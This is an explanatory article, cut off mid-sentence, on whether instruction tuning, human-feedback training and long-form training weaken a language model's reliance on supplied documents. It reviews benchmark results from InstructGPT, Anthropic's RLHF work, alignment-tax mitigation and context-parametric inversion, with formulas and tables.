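# Whether training for long-form writing or from human feedback weakens a language model's use of supplied context

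## What does it mean for a model to use the text it is given?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It often has to answer from a document, such as a report that a user pastes in or a web page that a search tool fetches. Before release, developers train the model for several more rounds, mostly so that it will follow instructions and give answers people like, and sometimes so that it can write at length. Whether those rounds make a model worse at working from a document is disputed, and hard to discuss without first defining "using the text".

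Licences commonly require the licensee, the party that receives the rights, to get the owner's consent before passing those rights on to someone else. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), a study of how well people and models can guess terms missing from a contract, gives a real example of a clause that reverses this default by letting the licensee sublicense to any third party without asking. A model could be given the whole agreement, with this clause left in, and asked whether the licensee needs consent to sublicense.

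A base model, which has only been pretrained, treats the agreement and the question as a text to continue. It may write "No", but it may also write five more questions in the style of a law exam or begin another clause. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this kind of training, gives a simpler example, in which a base model given a question about the capital of France might go on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy. After chat training, the same model will almost always reply with an answer. That answer could be correct, such as "No, the sublicensing clause allows it", or fluent and plausible but wrong, such as "Yes, a licensee generally needs the licensor's written consent".

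We can't conclude from that wrong answer that chat training damaged the model's ability to process the agreement. The base model that rambled may have processed it no better, and the chat model may have processed it correctly but answered from patterns learned in training.

### Two sources of an answer

The wrong answer clearly comes from the model's training data, which included many licences, most of which required consent. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes parametric knowledge as what a model acquires in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other source is the supplied context, the text in the prompt that the model has to work from. Arbel and Hoffman say that any reader of a contract faces much the same distinction between the text of this deal and the pattern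 of other deals.

Most tasks need both contextual and parametric knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) builds separate test sets for tasks that need contextual knowledge, parametric knowledge or both. In the licence case, quoting the sublicensing clause takes only the text, explaining what a sublicence is takes only parametric knowledge, and judging whether the clause is unusual takes both. A model needs parametric knowledge even to read English, so drawing on it is a fault only when it displaces a text that settles the matter.

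### Finding, understanding, relying, grounding, abstaining

People who ask whether a model "uses the context" may have any of five things in mind.

| Skill | What it requires | Example from the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage | Locating the relevant words in the supplied context | Returning the sublicensing clause from page 40 of 60 |
| Comprehension | Answering correctly from a text that contradicts nothing the model knows | Working out when a royalty falls due under an ordinary payment clause |
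| Context reliance | Answering in line with the text when parametric knowledge points the other way | "No consent needed", although most licences require it |
| Grounding | Writing an answer whose claims have support in the text | A summary of the licensee's rights that adds no invented notice period |
| Abstaining | Reporting that the text does not contain the answer | "The agreement does not address sublicensing", once someone has deleted the clause |

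Finding information in the text is the easiest part to test. In a needle test, the experimenter hides one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it. A model can often succeed by matching words in the question to words in the text, which requires much less than understanding them. Suppose one clause of a contract allows sublicences and another, thirty pages later, ends every sublicence when the main licence ends. Both clauses may be easy to find, but the model has to combine them to answer whether a sublicensee keeps its rights after termination. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes training data divided in the same way, into questions about one short segment and questions that combine two or more.

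Context reliance has meaning only where there is a knowledge conflict. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) defines the common type as a prompt that contradicts what the model has stored in its parameters, and says this often happens because the document is newer than the training data. To measure reliance, an experimenter must first establish what the model would answer without the document. *Task Matters* counts an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it under every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. Context reliance is then the share of such conflicts in which the model's answer follows the text.

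A high share is not always good, because a model with perfect context reliance would repeat every mistake in every document. The licence is an easy case because the answer depends on its own wording, not on what licences usually contain. A pasted article that gives the wrong date for a famous battle is harder. The model should report the printed date, perhaps with a warning, if the user wants a summary of the article, but not if the user wants to know when the battle took place.

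A claim in a written answer is grounded if the supplied text supports it, whether or not the claim is true. *Conflicts in Texts* uses "hallucination" for outputs that depart from real-world facts and for outputs that depart from the given input, but only the second kind is a failure of grounding. For example, "Sublicensees usually sign a written agreement" may be true without having any support in this licence. A false claim is still grounded if it was copied faithfully from a mistaken document.

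Whether a model should abstain depends on the request as well as the text. Arbel and Hoffman removed a clause from each contract and asked for a prediction of the missing clause, so a good guess was the right response. If a user instead asks what the contract provides on that point, the model should answer that it contains no such term, and presenting the guess as part of the contract would be an error.

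### The training pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, most of it from the web. Every token counts towards the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The result is the base model.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, comes after pretraining. Developers collect example prompts with good answers, wrap them in a chat template (markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's), and train the model to imitate the answers. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but Lambert explains that developers mask the prompt so that the loss is computed only on the answer. If a prompt contains a contract, the model isn't trained to predict the contract's wording. It learns to read the contract only as far as this helps it predict the answer,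 so an example whose answer doesn't depend on the contract teaches it very little about reading one. According to Lambert, the number of examples used in this stage grew from roughly 10,000 for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later recipes, to about a million, mostly synthetic, for Tülu 3, an open model family from 2024.

Preference training comes next. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the raters are people, and their choices train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Developers fit the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from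 where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that goal as a formula, which in compact form is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. In the licence case it holds both the agreement and the question.
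- $y$ is an answer that the model writes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and answers.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$; $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own weights.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which stays fixed.
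- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the same prompts and answers, and is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.
- $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its start, and a smaller one leaves more room to chase reward.

The document appears in this formula only as part of $x$. Training rewards a faithful answer only if the reward model scores it higher. The divergence term also covers only prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If few of those prompts contain documents, the penalty does little directly to prevent changes in how the model uses documents.

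Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective above: the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

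where $\pi$ is that best model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m_w-\beta m_l)\big],\qquad m_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

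Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. On a logarithmic scale, $m_w$ and $m_l$ measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ now runs over the labelled pairs. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, $m_w$ and $m_l$ are both zero, so the bracket is zero and the loss on a pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

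The DPO loss has the same form whether a person or another AI model picks the preferred response $y_w$. A model trained with DPO on AI-labelled pairs has had preference training but no human feedback in the strict sense, so evidence about it bears only indirectly on RLHF.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). A program checks the model's answer and rewards the model only if the answer passes. This works well for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. A program could mark a yes-or-no answer about sublicensing against an answer key, but a page of advice about the licence is much harder to mark that way.

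Lambert and colleagues also released a checkpoint after each stage. Anyone can put the licence question to the Llama 3.1 base model and to the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions, and see at which stage the answer changes. Comparing only a base model with a finished chat model does not show which stage made the difference. Not all developers train in the order SFT, DPO, RLVR. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a large round of RLVR before its main supervised round. By 2026, Lambert reports, several developers were training separate specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then combining their skills in one final model by training it on the specialists' evaluations of its own outputs.

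### Long-form training

Long-form training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning meant to make a model write texts of thousands of words. It needs separate data because ordinary post-training answers are short, typically under 2,000 tokens according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). To extend the output to 8,192 tokens, the team took long texts from the pretraining data, had a model generate requests that those texts could answer, set constraints on output length, and filtered out poor pairs. Liu and colleagues list another dataset for long-form training, LongWriter-6k, with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words.

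In a long-form training example, the prompt may be a line or two while the answer runs for pages, so nearly all the loss is computed on text that has no source in the prompt. The model practises continuing a long piece from parametric knowledge and its own earlier paragraphs. A question about a 60-page licence, by contrast, has a very long input and perhaps a one-word answer. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat understanding long inputs and generating long outputs as two separate abilities, with separate benchmarks. Long-form data can include source documents, and a request for a ten-page report on the licence would exercise both abilities. Whether a training set contains such requests matters more for how well the model learns to read than the length of its answers does.

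### Ability and default behaviour

Suppose the chat model gives the wrong answer about consent, but gets it right when the user tells it to answer only from the agreement and quote the relevant clause. The model could read the clause all along, but training had changed its default behavior. If every reasonable instruction had failed, while the base model succeeded with a suitable prompt, there would be a much stronger case that the chat model had lost the ability.

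Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that the notion of a capability has had little scrutiny, considering how much effort now goes into testing for capabilities. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a working definition. A model has a capability if its average performance, over a range of queries and a range of prompts, stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A latent capability is one that prompting can draw out, or steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs. An absent capability requires further training. Much hangs on the range of prompts. With only the plain question, the test measures default behaviour, and adding instructions and worked examples brings it closer to ability. Success under one fair prompt shows that the ability exists, whereas failure under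 twenty leaves open a twenty-first. (A prompt that gives the answer away shows nothing at all about reading.)

The same caution applies to the base model. If it fails because it continued the exam paper instead of answering, the failure is one of format, and a tuned model that scores higher may not be any better at reading the text.

Researchers can also look for the difference between default behaviour and ability within one experiment. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrain small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tune them on sequences that never use some of its rules. They measure how often a model still writes with those rules, which shows its default behaviour. They also test whether it can still interpret those rules when they appear earlier in a sequence, which is much closer to a measure of ability.

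Researchers disagree about how much of post-training changes a model's default behavior rather than its abilities. Lambert describes an "elicitation view", in which post-training mostly draws out what the base model could already do. If this is right, post-training is less likely to remove a model's ability to read supplied text, but it could still change what the model does by default. Lambert expects the view to hold only for lighter post-training recipes, because developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

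The damage is usually called the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the forgetting of pretrained abilities under RLHF, and measures it as the fall in benchmark scores from the instruction-tuned model to the model after RLHF. This measure excludes any changes already caused by instruction tuning. A benchmark score also reflects how a model responded to one set of prompts, so a lower score could come from lost ability, a new default behavior, or both.

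## What did the first studies of human feedback find about reading comprehension?

OpenAI's InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3, the 2020 base model it was trained from, on several standard tests, including some in which the model answers questions about a paragraph. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of drop an "alignment tax". About 40 contractors wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked the models' outputs for RLHF. Labellers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

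### The falls on SQuAD and DROP

SQuAD 2.0 pairs background paragraphs with short questions, some of which the paragraph can't answer. The prompt includes an instruction to write "Not in background" in those cases. DROP requires some counting or comparing. For example, one paragraph gives the percentage of a city's people in each age band, and the question is which band was second largest. QuAC presents several questions about one paragraph as a conversation.

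All three tests use an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of a reference answer, and which drops for both missing and extra words. Ouyang and colleagues ran each test zero-shot, with only an instruction, and few-shot, with a few other paragraphs, questions and answers placed first (four for SQuAD and DROP, two for QuAC). These are the F1 scores, out of 100, of the 175-billion-parameter models:

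| Test | GPT-3 (base) | Supervised | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, zero-shot | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| QuAC, few-shot | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |

These models are old, and even GPT-3's best DROP score is poor by current standards. Codesota, a website that collects published results, lists a DROP score of 87.8 for MiniMax-Text-01, a model from 2025.

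In the few-shot rows, most of the drop appears at the human feedback stage. Supervised training lowered the SQuAD score by about 4 points but did not lower the DROP or QuAC scores, while the model with plain RLHF ended up 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD, 7.5 on DROP and 9 on QuAC. Subtracting one column from the next gives only a rough estimate of each stage's effect, because the RLHF models didn't start from the supervised model in the table. That model went through the example answers 16 times, whereas the RLHF models started from a checkpoint that had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in.

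### What a lower F1 score shows

On zero-shot DROP, by contrast, most of the fall came with supervised training, which lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.8. With four worked examples in the prompt, the supervised model matched GPT-3, so it could evidently read the paragraphs and do the arithmetic about as well. The examples most likely corrected the form of its answers. For the question about age bands, the reference answer is "25 to 44", and the correct reply "People aged 25 to 44 were second" has an F1 of only 0.6 because of its extra words.

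The few-shot falls after RLHF are harder to dismiss, since the examples show the model what an answer should look like. They still don't prove that the model read less well. A few-shot prompt is a long document with a repeating pattern, which is exactly the kind of thing a base model is good at continuing. RLHF may have weakened that skill and left reading alone. (Developers later moved towards testing chat models zero-shot, though RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes a mix of the two as late as 2024.)

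The scoring also casts doubt on these results. SQuAD's score depends partly on whether a model abstains in the expected words, so a model that answers an unanswerable question with "The paragraph gives no date" earns almost nothing, even though it has read the passage correctly. Ouyang and colleagues also cut every output at the first line break, which would remove any answer that came after an introductory line. Line breaks later caused scoring errors on DROP. Many good models had F1 scores below 10 on Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, and the company found that its scoring code sometimes ignored a correct number if a line break followed it.

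The RTE test in the InstructGPT paper avoids these problems. The model reads a short passage and judges whether a conclusion follows from it. The experimenters compare the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No", so wording can't affect the score. After plain RLHF, the largest model improved from 56% to 70% zero-shot and from 61% to 71% few-shot. RTE has only 277 questions, GPT-3 was not far above chance before RLHF, and the 6-billion-parameter model fell from 68% to 59% few-shot. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with a general loss of reading ability in the largest model.

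A lower few-shot F1 means that the model produced the expected words less often when given few-shot prompts. That is a real loss for a company whose software relies on such prompts, whatever the cause. One would also need to know that the low-scoring answers were wrong in substance to conclude that comprehension itself got worse.

### Mixing pretraining text back in

Ouyang and colleagues repaired much of the fall by having the model practise its old task during RLHF. They added a term to the objective:

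$$\text{RLHF objective}\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The new term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text $x$ drawn from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. The final version used $\gamma=27.8$ and eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes. "InstructGPT" normally refers to this version. Its few-shot SQuAD score equals GPT-3's, and its few-shot DROP score is 2 points lower. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of the version trained without the new term.

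A simpler remedy would be to raise $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised it to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, and measured divergence from GPT-3 itself. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't recover, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty covers only the training prompts, while pretraining text covers nearly every kind of writing. Few of the training prompts came with a document. In a sample that contractors sorted by type, summarising, answering from a given text and extracting information together made up 8.7% of prompts, and rewriting another 6.6%.

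Pretraining text may have preserved the model's reading comprehension, or it may have preserved the ability to continue a patterned document, which helps with few-shot prompts. The second explanation can't fully account for the recovery, because SQuAD scores also rose by 16 points with zero-shot prompts, which have no pattern to continue.

### Fewer invented facts

In the same paper, however, InstructGPT made up information less often than GPT-3 when answering customers' "closed-domain" requests, such as summaries and questions about a supplied text, where the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the input. Labellers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

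This result is consistent with the falls on SQuAD and DROP. The worst falls were in the models without the pretraining mix, while the 21% is for InstructGPT proper. The two results also measure different skills. A model that answers the question about age bands with "18 to 24", the largest band, has failed at comprehension without inventing anything. Conversely, GPT-3 might give the right answer and then add made-up details after a line break. The F1 test counts only the text before the line break, so the answer would get full marks, but a labeller would see all of it and mark it as containing invented facts.

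Some of the improvement may also reflect the choice of prompts, which customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The improvement also can't be attributed to RLHF specifically, because the comparison is between a base model and a finished one. In the paper's chart of these ratings, the supervised model invented facts less often than the models that went on to RLHF.

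An earlier OpenAI experiment isolates the effect of feedback better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They used 60,000 human choices between candidate summaries and, in the main version, no supervised training on example summaries. They checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements the source didn't support. After training, the number of accurate summaries rose from 6 to 29 out of 30 for news articles and from 6 to 26 out of 30 for Reddit posts.

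The model achieved this by copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit posts. Versions that also had supervised training paraphrased far more but were accurate far less often (in 20 of 30 and 11 of 30 summaries), often because they swapped names or wrongly merged sentences. The labellers' instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people, by 84% to 16% for news, but slightly preferred the article's first three sentences to the model's summaries.

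Human feedback can make a model much more faithful to a document, at least if every training prompt contains one and raters penalise errors. But copying a true sentence from the document takes very little comprehension. The model did learn to vary what it copied, and it usually skipped greetings at the start of a post. GPT-2 also skipped them before it was trained on feedback, so this small sign of selective reading may not have come from the feedback.

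### Large and small models

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published a much more positive result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether such training compromises a model's abilities and answered, for large models, "an almost-categorical no". Averaged over seven tests, their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than the base models zero-shot and equally well few-shot. Smaller models did much worse after the training. Bai and colleagues think large models forget less when they learn something new, and they warn against drawing conclusions about large models from small ones.

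InstructGPT's scores don't follow this pattern. On few-shot SQuAD, plain RLHF lowered the scores of the two smaller models by about 10 points each and that of the largest by nearly 18. The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues used neither SQuAD nor DROP, and most of their tests, such as school science questions and everyday common sense, give the model no substantial document to read. LAMBADA comes closest to testing reading, since the model must predict the last word of a passage and usually needs the earlier sentences to do so. The large models got worse only on TriviaQA, which researchers often use without documents to test what a model learned in training. These results are good evidence that RLHF need not make a large model less capable in general, but weak evidence about answering from a supplied text, where OpenAI had found the losses.

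Bai and colleagues also added human judgements of summaries to their feedback data and found no loss in accuracy, but that experiment tested the model that scores answers, not the one that writes them.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin and colleagues used SQuAD and DROP again, this time to test OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. They first instruction-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, then trained it on human preferences collected by Anthropic. Their main method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the language model trained on those answers.

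Reading comprehension kept falling as the reward rose, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The baseline was the instruction-tuned model, so the damage came from the feedback stage. The damage grew as training went on, so a single bad checkpoint is unlikely to explain it. But the study measured reading by F1, so the doubts about answer form apply here too, and it used the kind of small model that Bai and colleagues had warned about.

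Lin and colleagues then compared ways to limit the damage, such as stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. All of these protected the old abilities at the expense of reward. The best trade-off overall came from simply averaging the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF and $\theta$ is the model after it. Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which keeps a fifth of the change RLHF made, and report that this reduced the alignment tax without hurting performance on the preference task.

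Their explanation uses a simplified model of classification. Suppose that each of two models relies on $n$ features of the input, that they have $n_o$ of these in common, and that each feature misleads with probability $p$. Averaging lets the combined model draw on more features, and these are less likely to fail all at once. If the two models do unrelated tasks, averaging gains nothing. If the tasks are very similar, the gain in accuracy is

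$$F_p(c\,s)-F_p(s),\qquad s=(1-p)\sqrt{n},\quad c=\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}$$

where $F_p$ is a function that rises with its input. When the models share all their features, $n_o=n$, so $c=1$ and the two terms cancel. When they share none, $c=\sqrt{2}$, and the input to the first term is about 41% larger than the input to the second.

Reading a paragraph and pleasing a rater both need basic features, such as good representations of words, which a network computes in its early layers. The theory therefore predicts that averaging will help most in those layers. Lin and colleagues split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the early block improved both the reward and the scores on ordinary tasks. They then gave each block its own ratio, chosen to maximise reward while keeping the mean ratio at $\alpha$, and got a better trade-off than with a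 single ratio.

They also tried this refined version on Zephyr-7B-β, which is built on Mistral-7B. With $\alpha=0.2$, reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93 F1, and the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of a reference model rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. Zephyr-7B-Gemma's reading score rose from 41.15 to 42.45. Zephyr's developers trained the Mistral version with DPO on AI-labelled pairs, so this isn't strictly evidence about human feedback. The comparison also leaves out the model before DPO, so although averaging raised the reading score by 1.5 points, we can't tell how much DPO had lowered it.

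When Lin and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the feedback stage, much as OpenAI had done, the model scored higher on reading comprehension than it did with averaging, but lower on common sense and translation. Both teams, working with very different models, found that pretraining text protects reading scores and that a stronger divergence penalty protects them much less.

Later work suggests that how much performance a model loses through training from human feedback depends on what the reward measures. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) replaced human ratings with hand-designed rewards. Scores on a collection of ordinary tasks fell further when the reward no longer measured whether an answer was relevant to the question.

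### Where the evidence sits in the prompt

A model that can answer a question from a single passage may fail when that passage is among twenty others. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Lost in the Middle* with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer, and the researchers varied its position. An answer counted as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it, so models weren't penalized for wordiness. Most models did best when the passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle.

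"Lost in the Middle" found that a model's accuracy depended on where the relevant passage appeared in its context, and that training after pretraining did not cause this. The base model MPT-30B already had a gap of nearly 10 points between its best and worst positions. Its instruction-tuned version had a gap of about 4 points and was more accurate at every position. The paper also compared Llama 2 base models with versions trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. At 7 billion parameters, both versions favoured passages near the end. At 13 billion, the extra training slightly reduced the bias towards the two ends, and at 70 billion it made hardly any difference.

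Because the Llama 2 comparison combines the two stages, it can't isolate the effect of human feedback, and a benefit from one stage could mask harm from the other. The task also tests finding a passage more than understanding it, and the tuned MPT model answered 31.5% of the questions correctly without any documents. Still, the Llama 2 chat models did not become more sensitive to the position of the relevant passage, as they should have if chat training as a whole had badly damaged their ability to locate it.

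## Why can instruction tuning raise and then lower reliance on context?

Testing a model only before and after a stage of training can miss changes in between. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models every 50 steps during instruction tuning and found that reliance on context rose and then fell, an effect they named in their title, *Context-Parametric Inversion*. They used only supervised training on example answers, so their results aren't evidence about training from human feedback (RLHF). But RLHF normally starts from an instruction-tuned model, which may already have gone through this rise and fall.

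### The rise and the fall

The team trained three open base models, Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, for up to two epochs (full passes through the data). The training examples came from three general-purpose collections: Alpaca, UltraChat and TULU, a forerunner of the data behind Tülu 3. Three sets of knowledge conflicts served as the test:

| Test set | Example prompt | Answer from the text | Answer from parametric knowledge |
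|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 500 people | A life of "Enrico Fermi", born in Vinci in 1452, who paints the *Mona Lisa* | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| 400 questions on invented world facts | A passage in which an earthquake in 2030 destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves to Herat | Herat | Kabul |
| Altered quotations | A request for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |

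A script swapped the names in the biographies, because the software used for earlier tests often left some of the original names in place. ChatGPT wrote the passages about world facts, and the position of the answer varied between passages. An output counted as following the text if it contained the text's version of the answer.

As Llama-2-7B trained on TULU, its context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. On the world facts alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining, and on the quotations it rose from 40% to 70%. The other models and training sets produced the same pattern. Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks, covering arithmetic problems, general knowledge, science questions and reading comprehension (SQuAD), kept rising, so a developer who watched only that average would have seen no reason to stop training early.

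The final 35% is still slightly above the base model's 30%, so in this run instruction tuning didn't make the model less reliant on context overall, but it did undo most of an early gain. Part of the early rise may come from the model learning to answer instead of rambling, but that can't explain the later fall.

Some of the fall in reliance might even be desirable. The Kabul passage describes events in 2030, so a user who asks for the capital of Afghanistan may well want the answer "Kabul". But the model was wrong on the quotations, because the user asked for a sentence ending in "heavy" and got one ending in "fonder". When Goyal and colleagues added an instruction to answer only from the supplied context, reliance fell in much the same way, so it is less likely that the model simply misunderstood the request.

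### Which training examples cause the fall

Overfitting doesn't explain the decline well, because on the quotations, context reliance peaked well before the model had finished its first pass through the data. Ordinary forgetting doesn't fit well either, because a model that is forgetting an unrelated skill gets steadily worse at it, whereas context reliance first improved. The pattern was also the same whether the team trained all of the model's weights or, as in most runs, only a small set of added ones.

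The model might instead have memorised facts during tuning that contradicted the test passages. To check this, the team asked about capital cities and supplied false passages, such as one in which Lyon is the capital of France. They then removed the examples that mention countries or their capitals, about 5% of Alpaca, from the tuning data. Context reliance still rose and then fell, so the model had become more inclined to answer from parametric knowledge even about facts it hadn't seen during tuning.

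A shortage of training examples with supplied text may contribute to the fall in context reliance, but the fall also occurs without that shortage. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include supplied text, and *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that context-dependent instructions are rare in three tuning sets. When Goyal and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on only the Alpaca examples with supplied text, its context reliance still fell after the early rise. The same thing happened when they trained it on SQuAD, even though every passage there contains the answer word for word and the model was getting better at SQuAD itself.

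The effect depended on whether the model needed the text to answer. If a passage mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument she played, the model can't know the answer without the passage. Goyal and colleagues call such an example "context-critical". If the passage is about Einstein instead, it is redundant, because the model has probably learned about his violin playing in pretraining.

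To separate the two kinds automatically, the team removed the text from each example and measured how much probability the model still gave to the reference answer. They then dropped the quarter of examples with the most predictable answers. After training on the remaining Alpaca examples, context reliance barely fell from its early peak, and with the remaining SQuAD examples it didn't fall at all. Having less data can't fully explain this, because reliance still fell when the team cut Alpaca to the 30% of examples that include a text.

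A text can also become redundant partway through an answer. In instruction tuning, the model is given all the earlier correct words when it predicts each word of the reference answer. Suppose the text names a country and the task is to list that country's five top goalscorers. Once the model has the first player's name, it can infer the country from it and recall the other four without using the text. Longer answers plausibly give the model more chances to do this.

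### How the balance shifts during training

Early in training, the model does badly on examples that require the context, so their high loss accounts for most of each weight update, and the model learns to use the context. As it does, the loss on those examples shrinks, and so does their influence. Most of the remaining loss then comes from examples where the context is redundant. For these, parametric knowledge predicts the answer better than the context does, so the model can reduce its loss further by relying more on that knowledge.

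A calculation with invented numbers shows how reliance on context can rise and then fall. It uses 50 examples of each kind and one word from each answer. If the model gives the right word a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$ and the push on that word's score is $1-p$. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the whole push goes towards using the text in one group and towards recall in the other.

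| | Emmy group (needs the text) | Einstein group (text is redundant) |
|---|---|---|
| Early: probability of the right word | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Early: loss per example | 3.00 | 0.36 |
| Early: total push | 47.5 towards the text | 15 towards recall |
| Later: probability of the right word | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Later: loss per example | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Later: total push | 2.5 towards the text | 10 towards recall |

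At first, the net push is 32.5 towards the text. Later, it is 7.5 towards recall, even though the loss has fallen in both groups and the average has dropped from 1.68 to 0.14. The training loss therefore does not show that reliance on context has started to fall.

Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Its input has three tokens: a context word $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The scores for the possible answers are

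$$z=a_c\,v(c)+a_s\,v(s)+a_r\,v(r)$$

Here $a_c$, $a_s$ and $a_r$ are the attention weights, which add up to one, and $v(\cdot)$ is the list of scores a token contributes to the possible answers. In a context-critical example, $v(s)$ doesn't favour any answer, but in a redundant one it favours the right answer more strongly than $v(c)$ does, because the model memorised the fact in pretraining.

If the relation token gets no attention, one training example pushes attention towards the context by

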